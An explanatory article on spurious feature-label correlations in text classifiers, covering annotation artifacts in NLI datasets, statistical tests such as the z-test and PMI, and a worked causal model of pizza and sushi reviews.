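# Which feature-label correlations threaten the robustness of text classifiers, and how to test for them

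## What a spurious correlation is and the four questions to ask about one

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. To build one, developers usually have people attach the correct label to each of many texts, then run a learning algorithm that adjusts the program until its outputs match those labels. Spam filters and tools that sort patient records by diagnosis are built this way. The program comes to depend on features of the text, such as the presence of a word, the length of a sentence or the number of words that two sentences share. The usual training procedure cannot distinguish a feature that bears on the answer from one that happened to accompany it in the collected texts.

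A feature correlates with a label when texts with the feature carry the label more or less often than texts in general, so that P(label | feature) differs from P(label). A spurious correlation is one that a classifier should not rely on, and researchers give different reasons why. In statistics, "spurious" has the settled meaning of not reflecting cause and effect, but *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 machine learning papers and found only 12 that defined the term causally. In 126 papers, the reason was that the correlation does not hold in new data; in 104, that it is irrelevant to the task; in 80, that it does social or ethical harm; and in 53, that a person would not use it. Some papers gave several reasons. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a correlation and still disagree about whether it is spurious,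 so it helps to ask about the facts separately.

### Two tasks

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. "The pizza was amazing" is positive and "the pizza was greasy" is negative.

In natural language inference (NLI), the classifier is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must predict whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

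In both tasks, the true label is the label a competent annotator would give the text. The classifier's output is its prediction, which may differ from the true label.

### The discovery of 2018

The example of the dogs in the field comes from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a 2015 dataset of more than 550,000 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers saw the caption of a photograph and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. Natural language inference (NLI) is about the relation between two sentences, so a classifier that receives only one of them should do little better than chance.

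In 2018 three groups independently trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone, without the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis's words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with a baseline of 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with a baseline of about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural model on ten datasets. It beat the baseline on six of them, with 69.00% on SNLI. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, reached the same finding with Naive Bayes, an old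 and simple method that weighs each word separately.

The clues came from the way people had written the hypotheses. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate it or to say that the people in it are sleeping. Poliak and colleagues counted words in SNLI and found that every occurrence of "Nobody" was in a contradiction, as were 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping" and 84% of those of "no". "Cat" was also associated with contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Workers wrote entailments by replacing "dog" with "animal" or leaving out a number, and wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a cause. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that the example in the instructions uses several of these strategies and had likely primed the workers. Length was also correlated with the label, as half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. Patterns of this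 kind are now called annotation artifacts.

A high hypothesis-only score does not always mean that a dataset is bad. In one of the ten datasets, the task is to judge whether a participant in an event had properties such as sentience or awareness. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.57% on it, while always guessing the most frequent label would score 65.44%. Anyone can guess without reading the premise that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues treated this as knowledge of the world, distinct from an accident of word choice.

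It was also unclear how much ordinary NLI models, which receive both sentences, depended on the artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had labelled incorrectly. The best of the three models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion but does not prove it, because the hard examples may be harder for other reasons as well, and the researchers did not change any feature in this comparison to see how the models' predictions changed.

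Replacing crowdworkers with language models has not removed the problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to three language models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) and trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the results. These classifiers reached between 86% and 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for one trained on human-written SNLI data. Negation still marked contradictions. GPT-4 also used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set of about 134,000 pairs, mostly to contradict whatever the caption described. Newer models may produce other patterns, but the method of checking is the same.

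### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

If the reviewers on a website like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with a positive label in their reviews, and counting words isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses the sentence "the pizza was amazing" to show two differences. First, some group of reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine a group that uses "amazing" as criticism. Second, changing "pizza" to "movie" usually preserves the sentiment, whereas many replacements for "amazing" make it negative.

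A structural causal model makes the second difference precise. It is a set of equations stating which variables produce which others. Let X₁ be the subject of the sentence ("the pizza"), X₂ the verb ("was", or "wasn't") and X₃ the adjective. Eisenstein's equation for the sentiment label Y is

Y := f(X₂, X₃, N),

where N stands for chance variation. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. X₁ does not appear in the equation, so nothing anyone does to the subject can alter the sentiment so long as the other two parts stay as they are. This is an assumption, and it rests on knowledge of English; no table of word counts could supply it.

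An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone. Setting X₁ to "the pizza" is usually written do(X₁ := "the pizza"). To estimate the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X₁ = "the pizza"), we look only at reviews that are already about pizza, most of which are favourable on the imagined website. To estimate P(Y | do(X₁ := "the pizza")), we would instead write "the pizza" into every review, whatever it was about before, and the share of favourable reviews would not change.

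A counterfactual applies the same idea to a single case, such as the label *this* review would have had if only its subject had been different. If changing the feature would leave the label of every text unchanged, the label is counterfactually invariant to that feature. Such claims are hard to verify because, as Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) note in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, nobody ever observes both versions of the same case. This is less of a problem for text than for medicine, since an editor can write the other version and ask an annotator to read it, but the edit may also change other things about the text.

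If the subject does not affect the sentiment, something else must explain why "pizza" goes with praise. One explanation is confounding, an association between two variables that arises because a third influences both. The food a reviewer ate determines the subject of the sentence and, through the reviewer's tastes, the adjective. Feder and colleagues describe a more serious case, a classifier that detects a diagnosis from several hospitals' clinical notes. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so formatting markers predict the diagnosis even though they have no bearing on anyone's health. The classifier then loses accuracy at hospitals outside the training data.

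The other explanation is selection, since an association can arise when inclusion in the dataset depends on both variables. If an editor has 100 reviews that mention pizza, 50 favourable and 50 not, and discards half of the unfavourable ones, 50 of the remaining 75 are favourable. The favourable share has risen from a half to two thirds without any change in how people write or feel about pizza. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models human bias in data collection as this kind of discarding. It does not claim that annotators literally work this way, only that the outcome looks similar. It also makes the much stronger claim that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even for a word like "amazing". *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) also suggests selection bias as a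 possible source of the patterns in NLI data.

### The four questions

With these terms in hand, four questions about a feature and a label are enough to work out whether a correlation is a threat.

1. Do texts with the feature carry the label more or less often than texts in general? Counting answers this, given enough data.
2. Would changing the feature change the true label? To find out, one has to edit texts and have competent people judge them, or argue from knowledge of the task.
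3. Would changing the feature change the trained classifier's prediction? This is reliance. One needs the classifier as well as the edited texts, but no annotator to measure the change.
4. Will the association be different in the texts the classifier meets in use? The training data alone cannot settle this, because it is a question about other data.

A correlation does damage when the classifier relies on the feature in a way that the true label does not, and the correlation then weakens or reverses once the classifier is in use. The answer to any one of the four questions cannot be inferred from the answer to another.

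"Pizza" shows that a feature can correlate with a label without affecting it, but a feature can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose four reviews are equally common: the food "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing". The first and last are favourable, or at least not complaints. Each of the words "was", "wasn't", "delicious" and "disappointing" then occurs in one favourable and one unfavourable review, so no single word predicts the label. Yet swapping any one of them for its opposite flips the label. Eisenstein concludes that a feature can matter a great deal to the label even if counts of single words don't reveal it.

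A feature can affect the label and still have an unstable correlation with it. Feder and colleagues give the example of the word "boring", which may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. They don't call the correlation spurious, because the word does make a review more negative, but its strength changes from one kind of product to the next. Bell and Wang give an example from outside language of a spurious correlation that is stable. The range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because both follow the phases of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so the correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, but it is dependable enough to predict one from the other quite well.

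A feature's correlation with a label in the data also doesn't determine how much a classifier relies on that feature. Gardner and colleagues gave trained NLI models single-word inputs. On SNLI, words that correlated strongly with entailment raised its predicted probability by an average of 14.7 percentage points compared with words that did not. On RTE, an older and smaller dataset, the increase was 2.2 points. These results don't establish how the models treat full sentences, because the two models had different architectures and single words are unusual inputs. But they are evidence against inferring a model's reliance on a word from word counts.

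Questions 2 and 3 are the easiest to confuse, because both are causal and editing a text can test both. One is about the feature's effect on the true label, which depends on language and the task, not on any classifier. The other is about its effect on a trained classifier's prediction, which retraining can change. If an edit changes the prediction but not the true label, the classifier relies on something it should ignore. If it changes the true label but not the prediction, the classifier is missing something. Eisenstein uses "counterfactually invariant" to describe the label, while *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) uses it to describe the predictor, as a formal version of what it calls "poke it and see what happens" testing. A claim of invariance therefore needs to specify whether the label or the prediction stays the same.

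Negation in NLI needs all four questions. Negation words correlate with contradiction in SNLI, but they also affect the true label, in no fixed direction. If the premise is the one about dogs in the field, changing "There are animals outdoors" to "There are no animals outdoors" turns an entailment into a contradiction, while changing "The pets are sitting on a couch" to "The pets are not sitting on a couch" turns a contradiction into an entailment. A classifier therefore needs negation words to predict the label correctly. For this reason, Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object to grouping negation with features a classifier can safely ignore, such as punctuation in a review. But a classifier should not treat "not" as evidence of contradiction regardless of the premise. Testing for this requires editing the hypothesis and comparing the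 change in the classifier's prediction with the change in the true label. A classifier that makes this mistake will probably do worse on other text, since according to Feder and colleagues the link between negation and contradiction appears in crowdsourced training data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

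## Listing the correlations in a dataset and why there are so many

The first of the four questions is whether texts with a feature carry a label more or less often than texts in general. A short program can check this for every word in a dataset by counting how often the word occurs with each label and testing whether the imbalance is larger than chance would produce. Gardner and colleagues proposed a test that several later projects use. They derived it from their claim that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, though that claim is more open to dispute than the test.

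### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature by itself gives information about the label. For every feature x, P(y | x) is then 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three, and all the information lies in how the features combine. They mostly take the features to be words, and they admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. They hold that understanding language is a competency problem, so a dataset in which some word predicts the label misrepresents the task.

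Few people would object to this assumption for NLI, since we can't infer from the word "cat" appearing somewhere in a pair of sentences whether one follows from the other. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reused the test only for NLI and duplicate-question detection, where they considered the assumption relatively uncontroversial.

Sentiment is a harder case. Gardner and colleagues concede that a film review containing "amazing" is more likely to be positive than negative, and that a system meant only to sort reviews accurately should use this fact. But their goal is to build a machine that understands how people express sentiment. A fluent reader knows that "amazing" also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences, and so reads the rest of the sentence. The correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in praise. If reviewers in the test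 set use it the same way, a program that only searches for "amazing" will label most of the reviews containing it correctly, and so will a program that understands them, so we can't tell the two apart by their scores on these reviews. To do that, we need a test set in which "amazing" occurs equally often with both labels. On this view the correlation is spurious, even though the word contributes to the meaning, because a program can use it to predict the label without reading the rest of the sentence.

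This is a good argument about how to test comprehension, but it is less useful for predicting which classifiers will fail in use, because "amazing" may go with praise in every collection of reviews a classifier is used on. Eisenstein calls the condition uninformative input features (UIF) and objects that it treats all single-word correlations the same, whether the word is "pizza" or "amazing". The statistical test is useful whether or not this objection is right.

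### How biased collection skews the counts

Suppose language did satisfy the condition, but people collected the data with a bias. In Gardner and colleagues' model, a person draws texts from a pool in which half of the texts with feature x have the label y = 1 and half have y = 0. When a text has the feature and the label 0, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. The person keeps every other text. The editor who discarded half of the unfavourable pizza reviews had r = 1/2 and ended up with 50 favourable reviews out of 75.

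To get the general formula, let f be the share of texts in the pool that have the feature. A collected text can have both the feature and the label 1 in two ways. The first draw may have both, which happens with probability f/2. Or the first draw has the feature and the label 0, and the person rejects it, which happens with probability fr/2. In that case the process starts again with the same chances as before. Therefore

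P(y, x) = f/2 + (fr/2) · P(y, x), which gives P(y, x) = f / (2 − fr).

The probability that a collected text has the feature with either label follows in the same way. There is one more term, for texts with the label 0 that the person keeps:

P(x) = f/2 + f(1 − r)/2 + (fr/2) · P(x), which gives P(x) = f(2 − r) / (2 − fr).

Dividing the first result by the second leaves

P(y | x) = 1 / (2 − r).

With no bias, half of the texts with the feature have label 1. The share is 52.6% with r = 0.1, two thirds with r = 1/2, as in the pizza example, and 100% with r = 1. The frequency f cancels out, so the same rejection probability skews rare and common words by the same amount.

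Collecting more texts in the same way does not help. If n of the collected texts have the feature, the observed share p̂ varies around 1/(2 − r) with variance

(1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n).

This is the usual variance, p(1 − p)/n, for a share p. (Gardner and colleagues print the fraction with an extra square, but their test does not use that formula.) As n grows, the variance shrinks but the centre stays at 1/(2 − r), which does not depend on n. More data therefore gives a more precise estimate of the same skewed value. If two-thirds of the reviews are favourable, that might be luck with 75 reviews but is very unlikely to be with 7,500.

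In the model, each correlation stays the same size as the dataset grows, and only the number of correlations large enough to detect goes up. When Gardner and colleagues applied their test to a random 24% of SNLI, they found far fewer significant words than in the whole dataset, although the same people had written the sentences under the same instructions. The result is easy to misdescribe, and Gardner and colleagues themselves write that realistic datasets deviate increasingly from competency problems as they grow. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) cites them for the claim that the correlations become more pronounced.

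### The z-test

The test compares the observed share p̂ of a label among the occurrences of a word with p₀, the share we would expect if the word were uninformative. It expresses the difference in standard errors:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

For three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3. When the labels are not equally common, it makes more sense to set p₀ to the label's share of the whole dataset, as *CKBP v2* (2023) did for an evaluation set of commonsense knowledge. The test then requires no theory about language, because it only compares the label's share among texts containing the word with its share among all texts.

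For a single word and a significance level of 0.01, z would have to exceed about 2.3. But SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and even if none of them had anything to do with the label, about 280 would pass by chance for each label. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Dividing 0.01 by 28,000 gives about 0.00000036, and the critical value of z rises to about 5. Solving the formula for p̂ then shows how skewed a word must be to count as significant:

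p̂ = 1/3 + 5 · √((2/9)/n).

| Occurrences of the word | Share that one label must reach |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 34% |

A word seen 10,000 times passes the test if 36% of its occurrences have the same label, instead of the expected 33.3%, but a word seen only ten times can't pass even if all ten occurrences have the same label.

The word "nobody" easily passes the test. Serrano and colleagues found it in 2,368 SNLI training examples labeled contradiction and in 13 with another label, which gives a share of 99.5% and a z of about 68. They counted the word in either sentence of the pair, which tends to understate patterns in the hypotheses. Workers wrote one hypothesis per label for every premise, so a word in a premise occurs about equally often with all three labels and pulls the share towards 1/3. Counting words in the hypotheses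 separately avoids this.

### Why almost any common word can pass

The linguist Adam Kilgarriff had already objected to tests of this kind in *Language is never, ever, ever, random* (2005). He argued that people choose words for a purpose, so the hypothesis that a word is unrelated to something else is practically never true. With enough text, a test will reject that hypothesis for nearly every pair, even when the connection is of no interest.

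His experiment randomly split 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two equal groups, then tested each word for a difference in frequency between them. If words behaved like independent draws, the error term in his test would average 0.5. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 for a set of more than 40,000 rare ones. The groups differed only by chance, but the test assumes that each word is drawn independently. He had randomly assigned whole texts, and a text that uses a word like "chandelier" once will probably use it again.

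Labelled datasets have the same problem to some degree. Sentences by the same worker resemble each other, and Gardner and colleagues count a word that appears twice in an example as two occurrences, although both must have the same label. There are then fewer independent observations than n, so z is too high. This doesn't matter for the word "nobody", but it could for a common word with a z of 6.

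Kilgarriff concluded that significance tests are rarely useful for finding associations in large collections of text. In a post to a linguistics mailing list, *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, Gries (2010) referred to a published rebuttal showing that the tests sometimes work exactly as they should once researchers correct for the number of tests. This correction deals with the 280 words that would pass by luck, but not with the size of the dataset. The critical value stays near 5 however often a word occurs, while the z of a word with a fixed skew grows with the square root of n. The pizza reviews have a z of 2.9 at 50 out of 75 and 29 at 5,000 out of 7,500.

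The list is long because writers and annotators have slight habits involving many words, and modern datasets are large enough to reveal them.

### Findings in real datasets

In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found many more significant words than earlier studies had reported. The two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", and the top word for entailment was "there". These clues would be hard to notice in a single example, but they fit the way workers wrote the hypotheses. A neutral sentence often adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and the example entailment in the instructions begins with "There are". Proebsting and Poliak found that "There" was an even stronger sign of entailment in data they generated with language models, and suggested that the models had copied it from the examples in their prompts.

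Serrano and colleagues left out such function words and listed the 50 remaining words with the highest z for each label. The list for contradiction includes "naked", "moon" and "pizza", and the one for neutral includes "birthday", "winning" and "siblings". They explain "favorite", another neutral word, by noting that the premises are photo captions, which seldom reveal what anyone prefers. A hypothesis about somebody's favourite thing is therefore usually neither entailed nor contradicted.

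Gardner and colleagues also tested prepositional-phrase attachment, the task of deciding whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. The phrase starting with "with" belongs to the verb in "We ate spaghetti with forks" and to the noun in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs." The researchers took ambiguous cases from the English Web Treebank, a collection of grammatically analysed sentences, and treated each pair of a verb and a preposition as a feature. Many of the pairs that also appear in a set of edited test sentences were above the threshold or close to it. Parsers had done poorly on those edited sentences, and the researchers suggest that reliance on such pairs could be the reason, though they did not test this.

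One of the pairs was "have" and "of". In a footnote, they say this pair is not an artifact, because "of" can attach to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions, so the pair almost determines the answer. The exception is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of English grammar rather than on the statistics, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that all simple correlations are spurious.

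Features other than single words can be tested too. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to pairs of adjacent words, the length of the hypothesis, the ratio of its length to the premise's, the vocabulary overlap between the two sentences, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. Some of these features strongly predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of the hypotheses with this property are entailments. A list includes only the kinds of feature that someone chose to count, so a list of single words would omit this one.

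Some datasets produce a short list. *CKBP v2* ignored words with fewer than 20 occurrences and found that 83 of 3,852 words were significant. The short list may reflect careful collection, but a small dataset would also produce one, so the number of significant words is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes.

### Comparison with pointwise mutual information

Earlier studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were independent:

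PMI(word, label) = log [P(word, label) / (P(word) · P(label))] = log [P(label | word) / P(label)].

When all labels are equally common, P(label) is constant, so ranking words by PMI is the same as ranking them by the label's share of each word's occurrences, regardless of how often the word occurs. In SNLI, a misspelling that occurs once, in a contradiction, has a share of 100% and a PMI of log 3, or 1.10. It therefore ranks above "nobody", which has a PMI of 1.09.

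Gururangan and colleagues avoided this by adding 100 to the counts before computing PMI. The misspelling's share then falls to about 34%, while the share for "nobody" stays at about 92%. This works, but 100 is arbitrary, and the ranking still favours words with an extreme share, so it brings out strong clues that are individually uncommon. None of the five words most associated with contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. With the z-test, the required share falls as the count rises, so the test also finds frequent words with a slight skew, such as "for" and "to".

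Ranking words by PMI is better for finding those that a model might treat as nearly conclusive evidence of a label, a use that Gardner and colleagues accept, while the z-test is better for finding every statistically significant departure from balance.

### Single words given to trained models

Gardner and colleagues tested whether the words on the list affect two trained language models released by other researchers, an ALBERT model trained on SNLI and a RoBERTa model trained on RTE. They assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label for which its z was highest, then picked the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest for each label. They gave the model each word on its own, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the two probabilities it predicted for the label.

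| Dataset | Label | Difference between high-z and low-z words |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | 14.7 points |
| SNLI | Neutral | 7.9 points |
| SNLI | Contradiction | 12.5 points |
| RTE | Entailment | 2.2 points |

The researchers think the difference on RTE is small because the dataset is small, with about a hundredth as much data as SNLI. They used single words as inputs, though these are unnatural, because swapping words within real sentences would mostly have produced nonsense. They think single words give a reasonable estimate of the model's general leaning, but the model may treat the same words differently in context.

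They present the result as evidence that even slight correlations influence a model, but the averages do not quite establish that. The high-z words for contradiction almost certainly include "nobody" and "sleeping", which correlate strongly with the label, and a few such words could account for much of the difference. Settling the point would require separate figures for weakly correlated words such as "for" and "to".

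### Significance, strength, effect and reliance

A high z can come from a strong correlation or from a large number of occurrences. If a word occurred 100,000 times in SNLI, with 45% of those occurrences in neutral examples, its z would be 78, higher than that of "nobody", but guessing "neutral" whenever it appeared would be wrong more often than right. Among actual words, "there" has the highest z for entailment in SNLI, but Proebsting and Poliak, who require a label to account for at least 80% of a word's occurrences, do not count "There" as a give-away word in that dataset.

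The list should therefore give a measure of strength next to z. The simplest is p̂ − p₀. Serrano and colleagues averaged its absolute value over all labels and all words with at least 100 occurrences, and got 5.7 percentage points for SNLI and 2.2 for MultiNLI. Both datasets have hundreds of thousands of examples, so this comparison is more informative than the number of significant words in each.

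Ravuru and Srivastava use the odds ratio, the odds of the label among texts with the feature divided by the odds among texts without it. In MultiNLI, the odds ratio for "never" and contradiction is 2.86. A language model proposes the features, and each stays on the list only if its correlation with the label is statistically significant, its odds ratio is above a set minimum, it occurs often enough, and it passes again on held-out data. The second test guards against chance correlations, but it can't remove a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

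A feature that correlates strongly with a label may or may not affect the true label. In the NLI data that a Llama model generated for *FinNLI* (2025), a dataset of financial texts, "may" had a z of 94.69 for the neutral label. This word can affect the label. If the premise and hypothesis are both "The bank may cut its dividend," the label is entailment, and replacing "may" with "will" in the hypothesis makes it neutral, the opposite of what the correlation would suggest. Hypothesis length also correlates with the neutral label in SNLI, but a writer can lengthen a hypothesis without changing its meaning. Both features would appear on the same list with a high z for neutral. A feature can also affect the label without appearing on the list, as in the four reviews of delicious and disappointing food, where each individual word had a share of exactly one half.

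The list also can't show that a classifier relies on any of the correlations, because it describes only the data. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) examined ten collections of scientific documents from six benchmarks for distinguishing human from machine writing. A simple classifier given only surface features, not content, matched or beat the winners of the corresponding competitions. In the collections of arXiv preprints, the main cue was whitespace left over from the way the human documents had been gathered. A detector's tokenizer, which splits text into units before the model processes it, determined whether the detector could use this cue.

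*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) found a weaker pattern in a synthetic training corpus. Five surface statistics ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. With more than 300,000 examples, a pattern of that size is highly statistically significant. The researchers trained one model on this corpus and another on a paraphrased version designed to neutralise the pattern, then tested both on neutral and adversarial questions. Accuracy was lower on the adversarial questions than on the neutral ones, by 2.1 points for the first model and 2.7 points for the second, so there was no sign that the first had learned to exploit the pattern. This is weak evidence because neither model got more than 30% of the four-option questions right on any version of the test, and guessing would get 25%.

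Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MultiNLI and edited texts to see which of ten listed features each model relied on. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds ratio was 10.01. Because both models had learned from the same data, no one could have predicted where they would differ from a list of that data's correlations alone.

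## Writing down how the data arose: a small causal model with numbers

To find out why a word correlates with a label, we have to write down how we think the texts and labels arose and work out which correlations would follow. Eisenstein did this for a tiny artificial language in which every sentence resembles "the pizza was delicious". This language leaves out almost everything about English, but we can calculate every probability in it by hand and see where each correlation comes from.

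### The equations and the grammar

Each sentence in the model has three parts: a target X₁ (what the review is about), a copula X₂ (a linking verb, such as "was" or "wasn't") and an adjective X₃. It also has two labels, the sentiment Y and the target label Z, which records whether the review is about pizza or sushi. Four equations produce all of these:

U := N_U

(X₁, X₂, X₃) := f_X(U, N_X)

Z := f_Z(X₁, N_Z)

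Y := f_Y(X₂, X₃, N_Y)

The N terms are independent random noise, and U is a background cause shared by the whole sentence. The last equation is the familiar one for sentiment and does not include the target. The second equation generates all three parts of the sentence together, so some targets may occur more often with some adjectives.

For f_X, Eisenstein uses a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for building sentences in which each rule has a probability. The first step picks a target and a sentiment:

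| Target | Sentiment | Probability | With α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | Positive | (1 + α)/4 | 0.4 |
| Sushi | Negative | (1 + α)/4 | 0.4 |
| Pizza | Negative | (1 − α)/4 | 0.1 |
| Sushi | Positive | (1 − α)/4 | 0.1 |

The parameter α lies between −1 and 1 and measures how strongly pizza is associated with favourable reviews. At α = 0, reviewers like both foods equally. At α = 1, every pizza review is favourable and every sushi review is unfavourable. When α is negative, reviewers prefer sushi.

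The second step generates the review's wording from its sentiment. A favourable review says the food "was delicious" with probability β₊, and otherwise that it "wasn't disappointing". An unfavourable review says it "was disappointing" with probability β₋, and otherwise that it "wasn't delicious". So β₊ and β₋ are the shares of favourable and unfavourable reviews that contain no negation.

Eisenstein allows several phrases in each position. For example, "is universally agreed to be" counts as a plain copula and "was the furthest possible thing from" as a negated one. The calculations here use one phrase of each kind and assume that annotators always recover the sentiment the writer intended.

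### A thousand reviews

Let α = 0.6, β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.8. Pizza is popular, and reviewers use negation in 10% of favourable reviews and 20% of unfavourable ones. In 1,000 reviews we would expect these counts:

| Wording | Sentiment | Pizza | Sushi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was delicious | Positive | 360 | 90 | 450 |
| wasn't disappointing | Positive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| was disappointing | Negative | 80 | 320 | 400 |
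| wasn't delicious | Negative | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 500 pizza reviews, 400 are favourable, so P(positive | pizza) is 0.80. "Delicious" occurs in 550 reviews, 450 of them favourable, which gives 0.82. "Was" occurs in 850, and again 450 are favourable, which gives 0.53. In general,

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2

P(positive | delicious) = β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋)

P(positive | was) = β₊ / (β₊ + β₋).

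"Pizza" and "delicious" would rank close together on any list of correlations, with z-values of 13.4 and 14.9. The biased-collection model of Gardner and colleagues would not distinguish them either. Getting these shares from a balanced pool would require discarding 75% of the unfavourable reviews that contain "pizza" and 78% of those that contain "delicious".

Editing the reviews shows which words affect the sentiment label. Exchanging "pizza" and "sushi" in all 1,000 reviews changes no labels, while exchanging "delicious" and "disappointing" flips every label.

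"Was" has a z of only 1.7, which is not significant, though the same share in 10,000 reviews would give 5.4. Yet exchanging "was" and "wasn't" also flips all 1,000 labels. Every label therefore depends on "was", even though its correlation is the weakest of the three. "Pizza" has one of the two strong correlations but doesn't affect any label.

Whether a word is a misleading clue also depends on which label we are predicting. Of the 550 reviews containing "delicious", 380 (69%) are about pizza. But by the third equation, the target label depends only on X₁, so changing the adjective can't alter it. A classifier that has to identify the food should therefore rely on "pizza", not "delicious".

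### Uninformative words that still affect the label

If β₊ and β₋ are both 1/2 and α stays at 0.6, the model reproduces the earlier example of four equally common reviews. "Was" and "delicious" each have a favourable share of 1/2, yet replacing either word with its opposite flips every label. The share for "pizza" stays at 0.80 because it depends only on α.

Even an experiment would not reveal the adjective's effect if we compared only totals. Writing "delicious" into all 1,000 reviews makes 500 of them favourable, and so does writing "disappointing". The average effect is zero because the adjective has the opposite effect in the half of the reviews that contain "wasn't". The definition of counterfactual invariance therefore refers to the label of each text, not to the overall share of favourable labels.

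Eisenstein draws two conclusions about the relation between uninformative input features (UIF) and counterfactual invariance of the true label:

- The true label can be invariant to a feature that is informative about it. "Pizza" is an example whenever α is not zero.
- A feature can be uninformative about the true label even though the label is not invariant to it. "Was" and "delicious" are examples when both betas are 1/2.

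Neither condition implies the other, because UIF concerns only the observed texts and labels, which anyone can check by counting, while invariance concerns texts that nobody wrote and requires a causal model.

### Three sources of correlation

The grammar can produce a correlation with the sentiment in three ways. The first is confounding between target and sentiment, which occurs when α is not zero and makes "pizza" informative. The second is a difference between β₊ and β₋, which means that reviewers negate more often in one kind of review than in the other, and makes the copula informative. The third affects the adjective, which is informative unless β₊ = 1 − β₋. This table gives P(positive) for each word under several settings:

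| α | β₊ | β₋ | Pizza | Was | Delicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, a test for informative words would find only the names of the foods, which we want a sentiment classifier to ignore. In the third row, it would find only words that affect the label.

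The balance needed to make a part of the sentence uninformative about sentiment becomes less plausible as we move from the food to the negation to the adjective. It is easy to imagine reviewers who like pizza and sushi equally, and a little harder to imagine reviewers who use negation exactly as often in complaints as in praise. For the adjective to be uninformative, negation must be as common in favourable reviews as plain wording is in unfavourable ones. If 10% of favourable reviews use negation, 90% of unfavourable ones must use it too, and hardly anyone writes like that. For all three parts to be uninformative at once, α must be exactly zero and half of the reviews of each sentiment must use negation.

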